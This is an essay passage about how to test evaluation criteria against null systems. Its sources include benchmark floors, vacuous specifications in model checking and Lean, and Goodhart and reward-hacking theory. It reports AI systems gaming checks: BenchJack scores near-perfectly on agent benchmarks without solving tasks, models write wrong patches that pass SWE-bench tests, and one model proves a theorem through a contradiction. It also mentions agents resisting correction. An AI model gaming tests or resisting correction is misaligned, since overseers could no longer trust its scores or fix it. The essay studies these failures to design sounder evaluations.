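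The designers could also accept anything that passes the detector, as Tononi did. That ends the regress by changing the goal to fit the score. This makes sense only if they would be content with a world full of whatever can pass using the fewest resources.

A score with a limited purpose may not need a general detector of agents. For example, the manager of a care home has a list of thirty residents, whom she and their families know. If the score covers only how those thirty are doing, posters and speakers won't be on the list, however lifelike. A machine could still mislead her about how the residents are, or about whether the woman in room 12 is the one on the list. To check, she has to be able to visit them without relying on the machine.

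## How can a criterion be tested with things that have no agency?

We know without a test that a blank page isn't an agent. Before using a criterion on harder cases, its designers can therefore check how it scores a blank page, or anything else that plainly lacks what they want to measure.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) recommend this for AI benchmarks in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* Their checklist includes running a program that gives only empty responses on every task and counting any task where it scores above zero as flawed. That is a good rule for tasks that require some work, but other null systems may score higher, such as one that always picks the same option on a multiple-choice test or one that sends a stock opening to a language-model grader. Designers should therefore try several null systems and use the highest score as the floor. If they try thousands, the highest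 score will be partly due to luck, so they should test that system again on fresh tasks.

Null systems can also score zero because the test is broken and fails everything. OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, relies partly on real websites. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to those websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its browser section, which lowered one system's score in that section by 28 percentage points. No null system would have revealed this. Zhu and colleagues suggest that designers also supply an automatic solver, which should pass every task.

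### Correcting a score for its floor

Imagine a benchmark of 100 tasks on which a null system passes 20 and a real system passes 60. If the real system's 60 include the 20 that the null system passed, it has passed 40 of the other 80, or half. In general, if *s* is the real system's score and *f* is the floor, both written as fractions, its score on the other tasks is

(*s* − *f*) / (1 − *f*).

On τ-bench's airline tasks, a program that did nothing scored 38% and the GPT-4o agent scored 35%, which gives (0.35 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38), or about −5%. A pass rate can't be negative, so the formula's assumption must be false here. The agent must have failed some tasks that the do-nothing program passed.

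The −5% also doesn't show how well the agent did on the tasks the silent program fails. Out of 100 airline tasks, the silent program would pass 38 and the agent 35. The formula gives −5% whether the agent's 35 passes are all among those 38, meaning it solved none of the other 62 tasks, or all among the 62, meaning it solved 56% of them.

Anyone with the result for each task can avoid the formula and report two scores, one for the tasks that the null system passes and one for the rest. Dropping the first group would be a mistake on τ-bench, because those tasks test whether a system refuses when it should.

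On multiple-choice tests, the same formula rests on a different assumption, that a pupil knows a share *a* of the answers and guesses the rest at random, with a chance *f* of guessing each one correctly. Her expected score is then *s* = *a* + (1 − *a*)*f*, and solving for *a* gives the formula. Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement used for the graders, has the same form. The correction formula misleads when the wrong options are tempting. A pupil who half understands the subject may choose them more often than she would by guessing, and her corrected score could then be lower than that of a pupil who guessed every answer.

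### Hiding half of the question

Some tests need a stronger baseline than a constant answer. In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "A man is playing a guitar on stage" contradicts "The man is asleep". Nobody can judge how two sentences are related after reading only one.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the second sentence of each pair. It was right about 67% of the time on SNLI, then a leading dataset, and 53% of the time on the more varied MultiNLI. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored about 35% on either. The people who wrote the second sentences had left clues in them, such as words like "nobody" when they needed a contradiction. These scores are now of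 historical interest, but testing a classifier on one part alone still works for any question that has parts.

The classifier's answer varies with the second sentence, so it isn't a null system, but its answer never depends on the first. That makes 67% a better floor for SNLI than one-third. A system with 90% accuracy has a corrected score of 85% if the floor is one-third, and 70% if it is 67%.

Even if the classifier that saw only one sentence of each pair had scored low, the dataset could still have been flawed. Suppose the answer is usually "implies" when the two sentences share many words. A program that counts shared words would then score well, even if neither sentence alone helped predict the answer. The same program would wrongly decide that "The dog bit the man" implies "The man bit the dog", because the two sentences contain the same words.

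### Requests that never come

Engineers who verify hardware and software encountered null systems long before language models existed. In model checking, a program checks whether a specification holds for every possible behaviour of a modelled system. A typical specification is that every request is eventually followed by a grant. Kupferman and Vardi point out in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* that a system satisfies this specification vacuously if nobody ever sends a request.

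Beer and colleagues had already found a way to detect this for a limited class of specifications, and Kupferman and Vardi extended it to a much larger class. In *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, Purandare and Somenzi describe the idea as looking for properties that hold and would still hold if strengthened.

Suppose a lift has the specification "whenever someone calls the lift, it eventually arrives". An engineer builds a model of the lift but forgets to connect the call button, so the model contains no calls and the specification holds. To test for this, the checker replaces "it eventually arrives" with something impossible. The new specification can hold only if nobody ever calls, so if it holds, the original pass was vacuous.

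If the button is connected, the new specification fails, and the checker can produce a counterexample, a run of the model in which someone calls the lift. The lift arrives in that run, so the run is also what Kupferman and Vardi call an interesting witness, an example of the system satisfying the original specification in a case where it requires something to happen.

The checker can also replace the other half of the specification. If it replaces "someone calls the lift" with something that is always true, the specification requires the lift to keep arriving whether or not anyone calls. A lift that stops at every floor all day would pass. Its behaviour doesn't depend on the button, so this second check detects it as a null system in that respect. Some buildings run a lift this way on the Jewish Sabbath so that observant residents needn't press a button. Purandare and Somenzi say only that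 such properties "often signal problems", so the engineer still has to decide whether this one does.

### Proofs about nothing

The same fault matters more now that language models write proofs and verified programs. Proof checkers such as Lean confirm that each step follows from the last, but not that the statement being proved means what somebody intended.

For a program, the statement consists of a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output. *VerusEval* (2026) notes that every program passes if no input can meet the precondition or if every output meets the postcondition. In either case, a program that does nothing would pass.

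An earlier version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems in Lean, contained an impossible condition of this kind. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a problem about an infinite word that repeats after a certain number of letters. The Lean version implied that the word doesn't match itself when shifted by zero places, but every word does. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a model proved the theorem without doing any combinatorics. The maintainers have since corrected the Lean version.

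*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a check that works much like the impossible arrival of the lift. The check replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and tests whether the proof still works. If it does, the proof never used the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other. A theorem about the zeros of certain integrals prompted this check. A translation of its Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics had seemed faithful, and only a review of the proof revealed the contradiction.

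Conclusions that are always true need a different check, such as trying to prove the theorem with the most trivial methods available. Such conclusions can be hard to spot by eye. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a set of graduate algebra problems, lists cases where the theorem looks normal but the main concept is defined as "True".

Even good mathematicians may not be able to rule this out quickly. *The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) comes with a Lean formalisation written by AI agents, and names vacuity as the most important failure that successful compilation can't exclude. One danger is that no geometric object meets the definitions. Constructing a known example in Lean would remove that danger, much as a run with a call in it does for the lift, but nobody had done so when the paper appeared. The paper's evidence against vacuity is indirect. For instance, the project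 replaced some results it had assumed from the literature with formal proofs, which would probably have failed if those results had been false as written.

These checks are reliable when they flag a problem. *ProofPatch* (2026) tested a set of them on Lean statements whose faithfulness to the original mathematics was already known. On a strict reading, the checks flagged 47 statements, and 45 were unfaithful. But they found only 5 to 8% of all the unfaithful statements. Most of the ones they missed were true and consistent statements about the wrong thing.

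With a detection rate that low, passing the checks is weak evidence that a statement is faithful. If half of 200 statements are unfaithful and the checks find 8 of those 100 with no false alarms, 92 of the remaining 192 are unfaithful. Passing the checks lowers the chance that a statement is unfaithful only from 50% to 48%.

*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) has an example of a specification that is too weak but not vacuous. A model had to specify that two paired numbers have no common factor, but it required only that they not both be even. This requirement accepts 3 and 6, which share the factor 3. A null program that always returned 2 and 4 would fail the specification, so testing with that program wouldn't reveal the fault.

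A high verification rate may also not show what the verifier checked. In *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), the Dafny verifier accepted 99.1% of the samples that one system produced for a set of programming problems, but only 1.9% tied the proof to a definition in the specification. The 1.9% figure measures how the requirement is written, not whether it is right. Despite the paper's title, the other samples needn't be vacuous, because a program can state the correct requirement somewhere else.

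### Giving each task a twin

A designer can make inaction fail by pairing each task where it is correct with a similar task where it isn't. For example, the designer can pair a request to change a non-refundable ticket with the same request for a refundable one. A program that outputs nothing leaves both bookings unchanged, so it passes the first task and fails the second. If the designer gives credit only when a system passes both, this program scores zero.

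The table applies this to a test made entirely of such pairs. The scores follow from the rules, and for the coin toss they are averages.

| Program | Score by task | Score by pair |
|---|---|---|
| Never changes a booking | 50% | 0% |
| Makes every change requested | 50% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin for each request | 50% | 25% |
| Refuses if the booking contains the word "non-refundable" | 100% | 100% |

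The last program just checks for one word. It passes because that word is the only difference between the twins, so the designer should vary the reason for refusing, for example by including a flight that has already left.

*VerusEval* similarly tests each specification on correct pairs of inputs and outputs, which it should accept, and incorrect pairs, which it should reject. A postcondition that is always true accepts every pair, so it fails on the incorrect ones. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) reports that tests expected to fail also help with repairs. Of its 110 programs, 4 had specification errors that the ordinary tests had missed. When a test that should have failed passed, the software reported this to Claude Opus 4.5, which then corrected all four specifications.

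The difference between the two cases in a pair determines what the pair excludes. A heater stuck on "off" can't pass a pair made up of a warm room and a cold room, but a thermostat can. The landlord who wants a caretaker able to cope with surprises needs a different pair, with a heater in one room and a cooler in the other. The thermostat passes only in the room with the heater.

### Where the answer came from

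Twins can also show whether a system worked out an answer or found it in the material it was given. In *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, Luo and Peng (2026) gave language models three versions of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. The first version had only the authorised material. The second added a sentence stating the correct answer, and the third added the same sentence with a wrong answer of the same type and similar length.

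A program that copies whatever the added sentence offers would score 100% on the version with the correct answer and 0% on the version with the wrong one. The three models in the experiment showed differences of 19.1 to 25.9 percentage points. Part of the difference can come from the correct sentence helping a model, and part from the wrong one misleading it. When Luo and Peng split the answer between two sources, so that neither revealed it alone, the two models they tested still showed differences of 11.8 and 14.6 points.

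Finding the answer also made the models harder to compare. The larger of two Qwen2.5 models led the smaller by 5.0 points with only the authorised material, but the lead disappeared when the correct answer was available. The models were fairly small and Luo and Peng planted the answers themselves, so the experiment can't show how often this happens on real benchmarks.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) examined 84 passes that five AI systems had earned in ordinary runs on a benchmark of professional tasks. It checked each pass against four conditions: the benchmark's own grader gives the same result again, the answer came from traceable work, the system's final report was true, and the result stays in the same band over five runs. Of the 84 passes, 19 (22.6%) met all four conditions. On a second benchmark, 42.2% of 180 passes did.

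The other 65 passes on the first benchmark were not necessarily undeserved, because a pass also fails this audit when nobody can rerun the grader offline or when the system succeeds only some of the time. On the second benchmark, unstable results were the main reason for failure. The audit still adds a check that the original score lacked, because a program that never did the task could hardly meet the condition about traceable work.

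### Requirements that only move the problem

A non-triviality condition is a requirement that designers add to a criterion so that null systems fail it. For example, requiring a corrigible system to also pursue its programmers' goal excludes the rock. Some conditions exclude the null system that prompted them but still allow a different one.

For the lift, an engineer might add a requirement that a call always remain possible. This would be better than requiring only that someone call the lift at least once. A single required call excludes the model with the disconnected button, but it would accept a lift that answers one test call at startup and never responds to its button again, if the model contains no later calls.

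*Sage* (2026) describes a similar failure in mathematics. Suppose a benchmark asks whether any whole number has a certain property. The designer has to write the question as a statement to be proved in Lean. If the statement is "there is such a number" and there isn't one, even a perfect mathematician will fail. To allow for both answers, the designer might write "either there is such a number or there isn't". A proof then always exists, but it takes one line and works for any property. A program that submits that line for every question gets full marks without finding any of the answers.

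A better repair would make the system choose "yes" or "no" and then prove its choice. A program that always chose "yes" would still need a proof, and no single proof works for every property. After repairing any criterion, designers should rerun the old null systems and then look for the least capable program that could pass the new version.

### Searching for worthless work that passes

People tend to try the null systems they can think of, so an automated search can help find others. Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, an AI system that examines a benchmark and tries to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, where it found 219 flaws and reached near-perfect scores on nine without solving a single task.

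One round of repairs to the benchmarks blocked nearly all of the methods BenchJack had found. But when BenchJack searched again, the share of tasks it could pass without doing them had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Wang and colleagues blame the basic design of the others, some of which run the system being tested and the scoring software in the same place.

On the four better-designed benchmarks, three rounds of alternately searching for flaws and repairing them cut the share of tasks that BenchJack could pass by exploiting a flaw from nearly 100% to under 10%, and to zero on two of the benchmarks. That is encouraging, but zero means only that BenchJack found no more flaws, and a different searcher might find some.

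Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how much the results of an audit depend on which model searches for faulty patches. The audit used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which a system has to fix a fault in real software and tests check whether it has. A language model tried to write patches that pass the tests but behave differently from the correct one. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8% with the same tests.

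The audit also found that a supposedly worthless submission can be good. When Rajan didn't show Sonnet 5.5 the correct patch, 31% of the "wrong" patches that passed were the correct fix. If nobody had compared them with the correct patch, the audit would have counted these passes as faults in the tests. A blank page doesn't have this problem, which is one reason to start with it.

These errors do more harm in training, because a model learns from whatever passes the tests. Rajan examined 873 successful attempts from a public collection used to train a coding model. In 19.4% of them, the patch behaved differently from the correct one on a case described in the task. Many of the differences were harmless, such as changes in formatting. A language model judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes, and the estimate ranged from 6.4 to 10.5% across three such reviews, none of which a person checked.

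Language models were also poor at repairing the tests. Of the new tests they wrote to block wrong patches, 61.9% failed the correct patch too. A model acting as judge marked seven tasks as repaired, but running the tests showed that only one was. A repair therefore needs to be checked with both a submission that should fail and one that should pass.

In Rajan's audit, an AI system attacked 61 science tasks and passed none of them without doing the work. Even if those tasks were a random sample, the true success rate for such attacks could be up to about 5%, and this limit would apply only to attackers of that kind. Rajan then altered correct outputs for science tasks, which exposed a kind of looseness in the grading that the attacks had missed.

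## Can any criterion exclude everything it was not meant to reward?

A general argument suggests that however many flaws searchers such as BenchJack uncover, there is always something left to find:

1. A criterion reads finitely many measured properties of whatever it scores.
2. Two things with the same measured properties get the same score.
3. For any set of measured properties that earns a pass, some non-agent has those properties.
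4. So, for every criterion that anything can meet, some non-agent meets it.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Premise 2 is nearly true by definition, because a score is a function of what the criterion measures. Premise 3 is easy to accept for a weight limit or a smile counter, but harder to accept for a test that seems to require a mind, such as a long conversation.

### A conversation made of stored replies

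In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed time, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block worried that judges are too easy to fool. ELIZA, a 1960s program that fits into about 200 lines, impressed people in short conversations mostly by spotting words such as "father" and replying with stock questions about them. Block therefore considered a stricter standard that doesn't depend on a judge, under which a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including remarks that nobody happens to make.

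Block then described a machine that would meet this standard in any conversation of limited length. McDermott (2013) quotes and examines the description in detail in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. Programmers fill a table with one sensible reply to every possible opening remark, one to every remark that could follow that reply, and so on for an hour of conversation. The machine finds the conversation so far in the table and prints the stored reply. Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking.

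The table would have to store a delay with each reply because, as McDermott points out, most people take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. The judges also mustn't compare their conversations, because they could identify the machine if it said the same things to all of them.

The larger problem is the table's size. Suppose the judge has only 50 possible remarks at each turn and the conversation lasts 20 turns. The table then needs about 50<sup>20</sup>, or 10<sup>34</sup>, entries. If each entry took up a single carbon atom, the table would weigh about 200,000 tonnes. At a billion entries a second, writing it would take about 20 million times the age of the universe. Fifty remarks is also far too few, because McDermott lets the judge type up to 500 characters, and even with just 26 letters and a space there are more than 10<sup>700</sup> messages of that length.

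So the table exists as a mathematical object, but nobody could build it or find it by searching. Whether this matters depends on what a pass is meant to show. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2011) warn against confusing excellent evidence that something has a mind with the fact that it has one. The table shows that passing doesn't guarantee a mind, but a pass can still be excellent evidence of one, because a machine that passes in the real world isn't using the table.

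McDermott also doubts that the table would be unintelligent. Programmers often make software faster by replacing a calculation with stored results. Given a working computer model of a human mind, someone could in principle apply such replacements automatically until only a table was left. McDermott argues that we should then credit the table with whatever mental states we credited to the original model. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a journal article, makes a different objection to Block. It accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes.

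A similar doubt arises about agency. A toy mouse could contain a table of what a real mouse would do after every possible history of a hundred runs. When a tester moves the cheese to the other side, the toy runs the wrong way a few times and then switches, because the real mouse would have done so. It would pass a test that changes the consequences and watches for a response. If passing makes the toy an agent, it isn't an example of a non-agent passing. The tester would have to look inside the toy if it isn't an agent because nothing in it chooses. The second view seems closer to what people mean by choosing, but it implies that no behavioural test of fixed length can establish agency with certainty.

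### Criteria that the table cannot meet

A criterion can measure more than behaviour. McDermott mentions Dowe and Hájek's proposal to also require that a program be of reasonable size, so that it can't simply store everything. A limit of one terabyte would exclude the table, which has about 10<sup>22</sup> entries for every byte allowed.

Size is another measured property, so the limit doesn't contradict premise 1, but it does remove the support for premise 3. Defending that premise now requires a non-agent that fits into a terabyte and converses sensibly, which Block's construction doesn't provide. A language model that no longer learns may be an example, since Kenton and colleagues' definition excludes most trained systems of that kind. But many people would reject comparing such a model to a toaster, so the example is much easier to dispute than a lookup table.

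Testers can also choose their questions after receiving the thing they are testing. Suppose a tester puts cheese on the left or the right 20 times. For any sequence of placements, someone could build a clockwork toy that makes the 20 correct moves. But if the tester tosses a coin for each placement after receiving the toy, the toy's chance of getting them all correct is one in 2<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million. The argument shows only that each sequence has some toy that would pass, not that a single toy would pass every sequence.

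Tossing coins doesn't exclude every non-agent, because a toy with a light sensor that rolls towards anything yellow would get all 20 right. Late questions work well against null systems and memorised answers, but a simple controller can pass if the task needs nothing more.

Premise 3 is plainly false for a few criteria, such as the care-home manager's score for thirty named residents, as long as she doesn't rely on a detector to recognise them.

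### When no proxy is safe from every comparison

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result for reinforcement learning. It compares a proxy reward with the true reward across a set of policies. The pair of rewards is hackable if, for some two policies in the set, one earns more proxy reward and the other more true reward. Otherwise the pair is unhackable, and switching to a policy with more proxy reward can never reduce the true reward.

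Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this pair of reward functions is unhackable. A policy that earns more proxy reward cleans at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, so even if it skips the kitchen, the owner is no worse off. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

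The two-room proxy was safe before, but it becomes hackable if the robot can act at random, a case that isn't in the original example. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, earns 0.5 from the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and nothing else earns 0 and is worth 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this nearly always happens. Their theorem has these conditions:

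- The environment has finitely many states, all of them reachable, and a finite number of actions greater than one.
- The set of policies contains an open set. Roughly, this means that it includes some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are slightly different.
- Neither reward function is trivial, meaning that neither gives every policy in the set the same value.

Under these conditions, if the two reward functions are unhackable, they rank all the policies in the set identically, so a proxy that ranks any of them differently from the true reward is either trivial or hackable.

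The proof uses visit counts, the number of times a policy is expected to take each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. A policy's expected reward is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. Each reward function therefore has a direction in the space of visit counts in which expected reward rises fastest. If two reward functions have different directions, some small step increases expected reward under one and reduces it under the other. In an open set of visit counts, a small enough step of this kind stays inside the set.

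Considering only good policies doesn't help, because the policies within a small margin of the best possible proxy reward still contain an open set. The same is true of policies that are nearly free of randomness. Considering only a finite list of policies does help, since Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward and almost any such list, some non-trivial proxy ranks the policies differently but is unhackable.

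*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) fixes a small gap in that second theorem by requiring that the visit counts of the listed policies not all lie on one line. If they do, any non-trivial reward function either rises or falls all the way along the line, so any two such functions rank the policies in the same order or in exactly opposite orders.

The same paper extends the impossibility result to simulators. Even with the right reward, a simulator that wrongly predicts the results of actions can rank two policies in the wrong order, and with large sets of policies this is essentially unavoidable. Limiting the comparison to a finite list of policies does not, in general, guarantee that the error can be avoided. The problem affects any criterion that tests systems in simulation, such as τ-bench, which uses simulated customers.

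These theorems set a very high standard, because a single misranked pair of policies among infinitely many makes a proxy hackable. They also don't imply that the over-rewarded policy belongs to a non-agent, or that anyone would ever train it. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". In their example, a dishwashing robot could in principle solve climate change and earn little proxy reward for it, but nobody expects it to find that policy while learning to wash dishes.

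### How likely a search is to find the failure

If one candidate in a million scores high but is worthless, someone who draws a million at random has a 63% chance of drawing at least one such candidate. If only one in 10<sup>34</sup> is like that, the chance is about one in 10<sup>25</sup> even with a billion draws.

Most searches aren't random, however. The program that tuned the AlpacaEval text needed only 384 steps because it kept each change that helped. Simple failures are also easier to reach than complicated ones. A model in training can easily start to output a colon or a stock opening, but nothing will lead it to Block's table. Testing a criterion with simple null systems is therefore useful, even though they represent a tiny fraction of the possible failures.

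Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimising a proxy goes wrong in small artificial environments, such as grids and randomly generated ones. They blended a randomly drawn true reward with a second random reward to make proxies that ranged from nearly identical to the true reward to almost unrelated to it. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder. Failure was therefore not inevitable in these experiments, though the figure depends on their mixture of proxies and isn't a rate for real projects.

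They explain the drop geometrically. Imagine a walker who wants to get as far as she can in a certain direction. She knows only that it is within 30° of north, so she uses north as her proxy. As she crosses an open field, every metre north is also progress in the right direction. Then she meets a wall that runs 70° east of north. If she follows it, she moves 0.34 metres north for every metre she walks. But if the right direction is 30° west of north, the wall runs 100° away from it, and each metre she walks sets her back 0.17 metres in that direction.

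In reinforcement learning, the field is the space of visit counts, and the walls are the limits on which combinations of counts any policy can have. Karwowski and colleagues prove that an optimiser can avoid the drop by stopping when

gain in proxy ÷ distance moved < sin θ × (steepest possible gain per unit of distance),

where θ is the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward. For the walker, θ is 30° and sin θ is 0.5. Her gain along the wall is only 0.34, so she should stop when she reaches it.

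Stopping can mean giving up further gains. If the right direction was 30° east of north, each metre along the wall would have brought her 0.77 metres closer to what she wanted. In the experiments, early stopping prevented the drop every time, but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The method also needs a reliable value for θ. If the true angle is larger, it may in the worst case do no better than optimising without a limit. A designer can estimate the angle by occasionally measuring the true reward, for instance by paying for expert judgement, but otherwise has to guess it.

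### When maximising a proxy leaves people worse off

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a machine that maximises a score covering only some attributes drives every omitted attribute to its lowest level. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth asks when this does harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used a condition called compactness, which says that the feasible states above any given level of utility form a closed and bounded set. Neth finds this condition too strong, because it excludes every utility function that puts a limit on how bad things can get, and also too weak, because it guarantees harm only if some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

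Neth proposes two other conditions:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its lowest level. Maximising the proxy then misses the best outcome.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted attribute is above its lowest level now, and every feasible state where it is at its lowest is worse than the present. Maximising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than they were at the start.

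Staff in the care home divide 100 hours between cleaning (*c*), which counts towards the score, and conversation (*v*), which doesn't. If wellbeing is √*c* + √*v*, it is highest when they split the hours equally, so Minimal Balance holds.

If the home already splits its hours equally, Actual Balance holds too, and maximising the score reduces wellbeing from 14.1 to 10. But if the staff of a badly run home clean for 10 hours, talk for 10 and sit idle for the other 80, wellbeing is 6.3, and a manager who cares only about cleaning will raise it to 10. Maximising the score is then better than changing nothing, but the score is still a poor substitute for wellbeing, and measuring wellbeing directly would be worth up to 4.1.

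Actual Balance seems very plausible for the smile counter. The world has people in it now, and it would be worse without them, however many smiling pictures it contained. The condition holds if the score omits the number of living people and people use resources that could go into pictures.

All of this concerns where the optimisation ends up. Neth acknowledges that the results don't show how long it takes to get there, and a great deal of useful cleaning might come first. The manager could stop when wellbeing starts to fall. That requires less knowledge than Karwowski and colleagues' rule, since she only has to know whether wellbeing is rising or falling, but even this can be difficult to tell. The harm may take months to show, and if there is flu in the home that winter, she may blame the wrong cause.

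### The argument for a limit on optimisation

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) concludes from this kind of uncertainty that developers need a "principled limit" on how hard they optimise general-purpose AI. Training never produces exactly the system that would do best on the stated objective, because model size, data and computing power are limited. The stated objective also never exactly matches what the developers want. How much harm these gaps do under heavy optimisation depends on their tails, and nobody can measure the tails of the second gap because nobody can write down exactly what the developers want. So nobody can say in advance when more optimisation will start to do harm. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity.

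They call the harmful case "a plausible default" because the objective leaves open many ways for a system to depart from what people want. This is a reason for caution, but not knowing which case applies doesn't make the worst one likely. It also makes their proposal hard to carry out, because we can't tell whether a particular limit is below the breaking point without knowing where that point is.

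The most serious part of their argument applies only to agents. They expect a capable agent with the wrong goal to resist correction, which could make the mistake permanent. Pumice can't resist, so a builder who finds it in her wall can take it out.

The blog post *All I know is Goodhart* shows that maximising a proxy isn't harmful for every possible goal. Suppose a nail factory's score counts straight pieces of metal. If the owner wants nails, a machine that maximises the score will fill the factory with useless rods. But the rods would suit an owner who wanted twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails. If errors in opposite directions were equally likely, the machine's best choice would be to maximise the score. According to the post, knowing that nobody wants what the second owner wants rules out many goals, so a machine that took this into account would not simply maximise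 the score.

One commenter replied that a single fact of this kind won't achieve much, because the machine can find another way to score high that the fact doesn't cover. Another commenter gave an example in which the goal is *x* + 2*y*, the score is *x*, and *x* and *y* can't add up to more than 20. At *x* = 2 and *y* = 10, the goal equals 22. Raising *x* to 10 uses up the spare resources and brings the goal to 30. After that, each extra unit of *x* takes away a unit of *y*, and at *x* = 20 the goal is down to 20. Someone who knew that the score left out exactly one quantity still wouldn't know when to stop raising *x*, because that depends on how much the missing quantity matters and how many resources are spare.

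As the pessimists say, a proxy's good record so far doesn't guarantee that it will keep working. In this example, the goal rises until the spare resources run out. But not every proxy has passed that point. Four-fifths of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments showed no drop. Skalse and colleagues, who doubt that learned rewards are safe to optimise, wrote in 2022 that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice with some care. A proxy is most useful when people optimise it only moderately and can still check the results by other means.

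### When a calculator passes

The strongest objection to the general argument is that its conclusion may not be a problem. A pocket calculator will get full marks on a test of 100 sums. That should please an accountant who needs the answers, but not a teacher who wants to know whether a pupil can add, which is why some exams ban calculators. The calculator lacks agency in both cases, so its lack of agency can't explain the teacher's problem.

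If "non-agent" in the argument is replaced with "something that the people who set the criterion would not want", premise 3 becomes the claim that, for any set of measured properties that earns a pass, something unwanted has them. This is false when the measured properties are all that anyone wants. For example, someone who only wants the answer to a sum can use a correct answer whatever produced it. The claim is more often true when the measurements are a sample of something wider. A card printed with the answers to a test of 100 sums would get full marks but would be useless for any other sum.

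The same distinction applies to the old complaint that AI sceptics move the goalposts. When a machine wins at chess or passes some other test of intelligence, sceptics often say that the test didn't measure real intelligence. Neth defends them because such tests are proxies, and it is reasonable to replace a proxy once its faults are known. But someone who only wanted good chess moves has no reason to change the test.

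The table shows which kinds of criterion the original argument covers, and whether a non-agent's pass is a fault.

| Kind of criterion | Can a non-agent meet it? | Is that a fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Measures exactly what people want, such as a weight or a correct sum | Often | No |
| Scores the answers to a fixed list of questions | Yes, with stored answers | Yes, if the list is a sample of something wider |
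| Draws its questions after the system is finished | Yes, if a simple controller or calculator can do the task, but a null system rarely will | Only if people want more than the task |
| Tests conversation and limits the program's size | Block's table can't, and other cases are disputed | Depends on what the conversation is for |
| Scores a state of the world by its appearance, such as smiles | Yes, objects can supply the appearance | Yes, if people are what matters |
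| Covers only named people whom someone checks in person | No | Does not arise |

Block's table, if anyone could build it, would be a problem for some users but not for others. A gardener who wanted an hour of advice about roses would have no complaint. A lonely man who wanted company might feel cheated when he learned what he had been talking to, even if every reply had been kind and sensible. He wanted somebody to be there, and he couldn't tell from the conversation alone whether anybody was.
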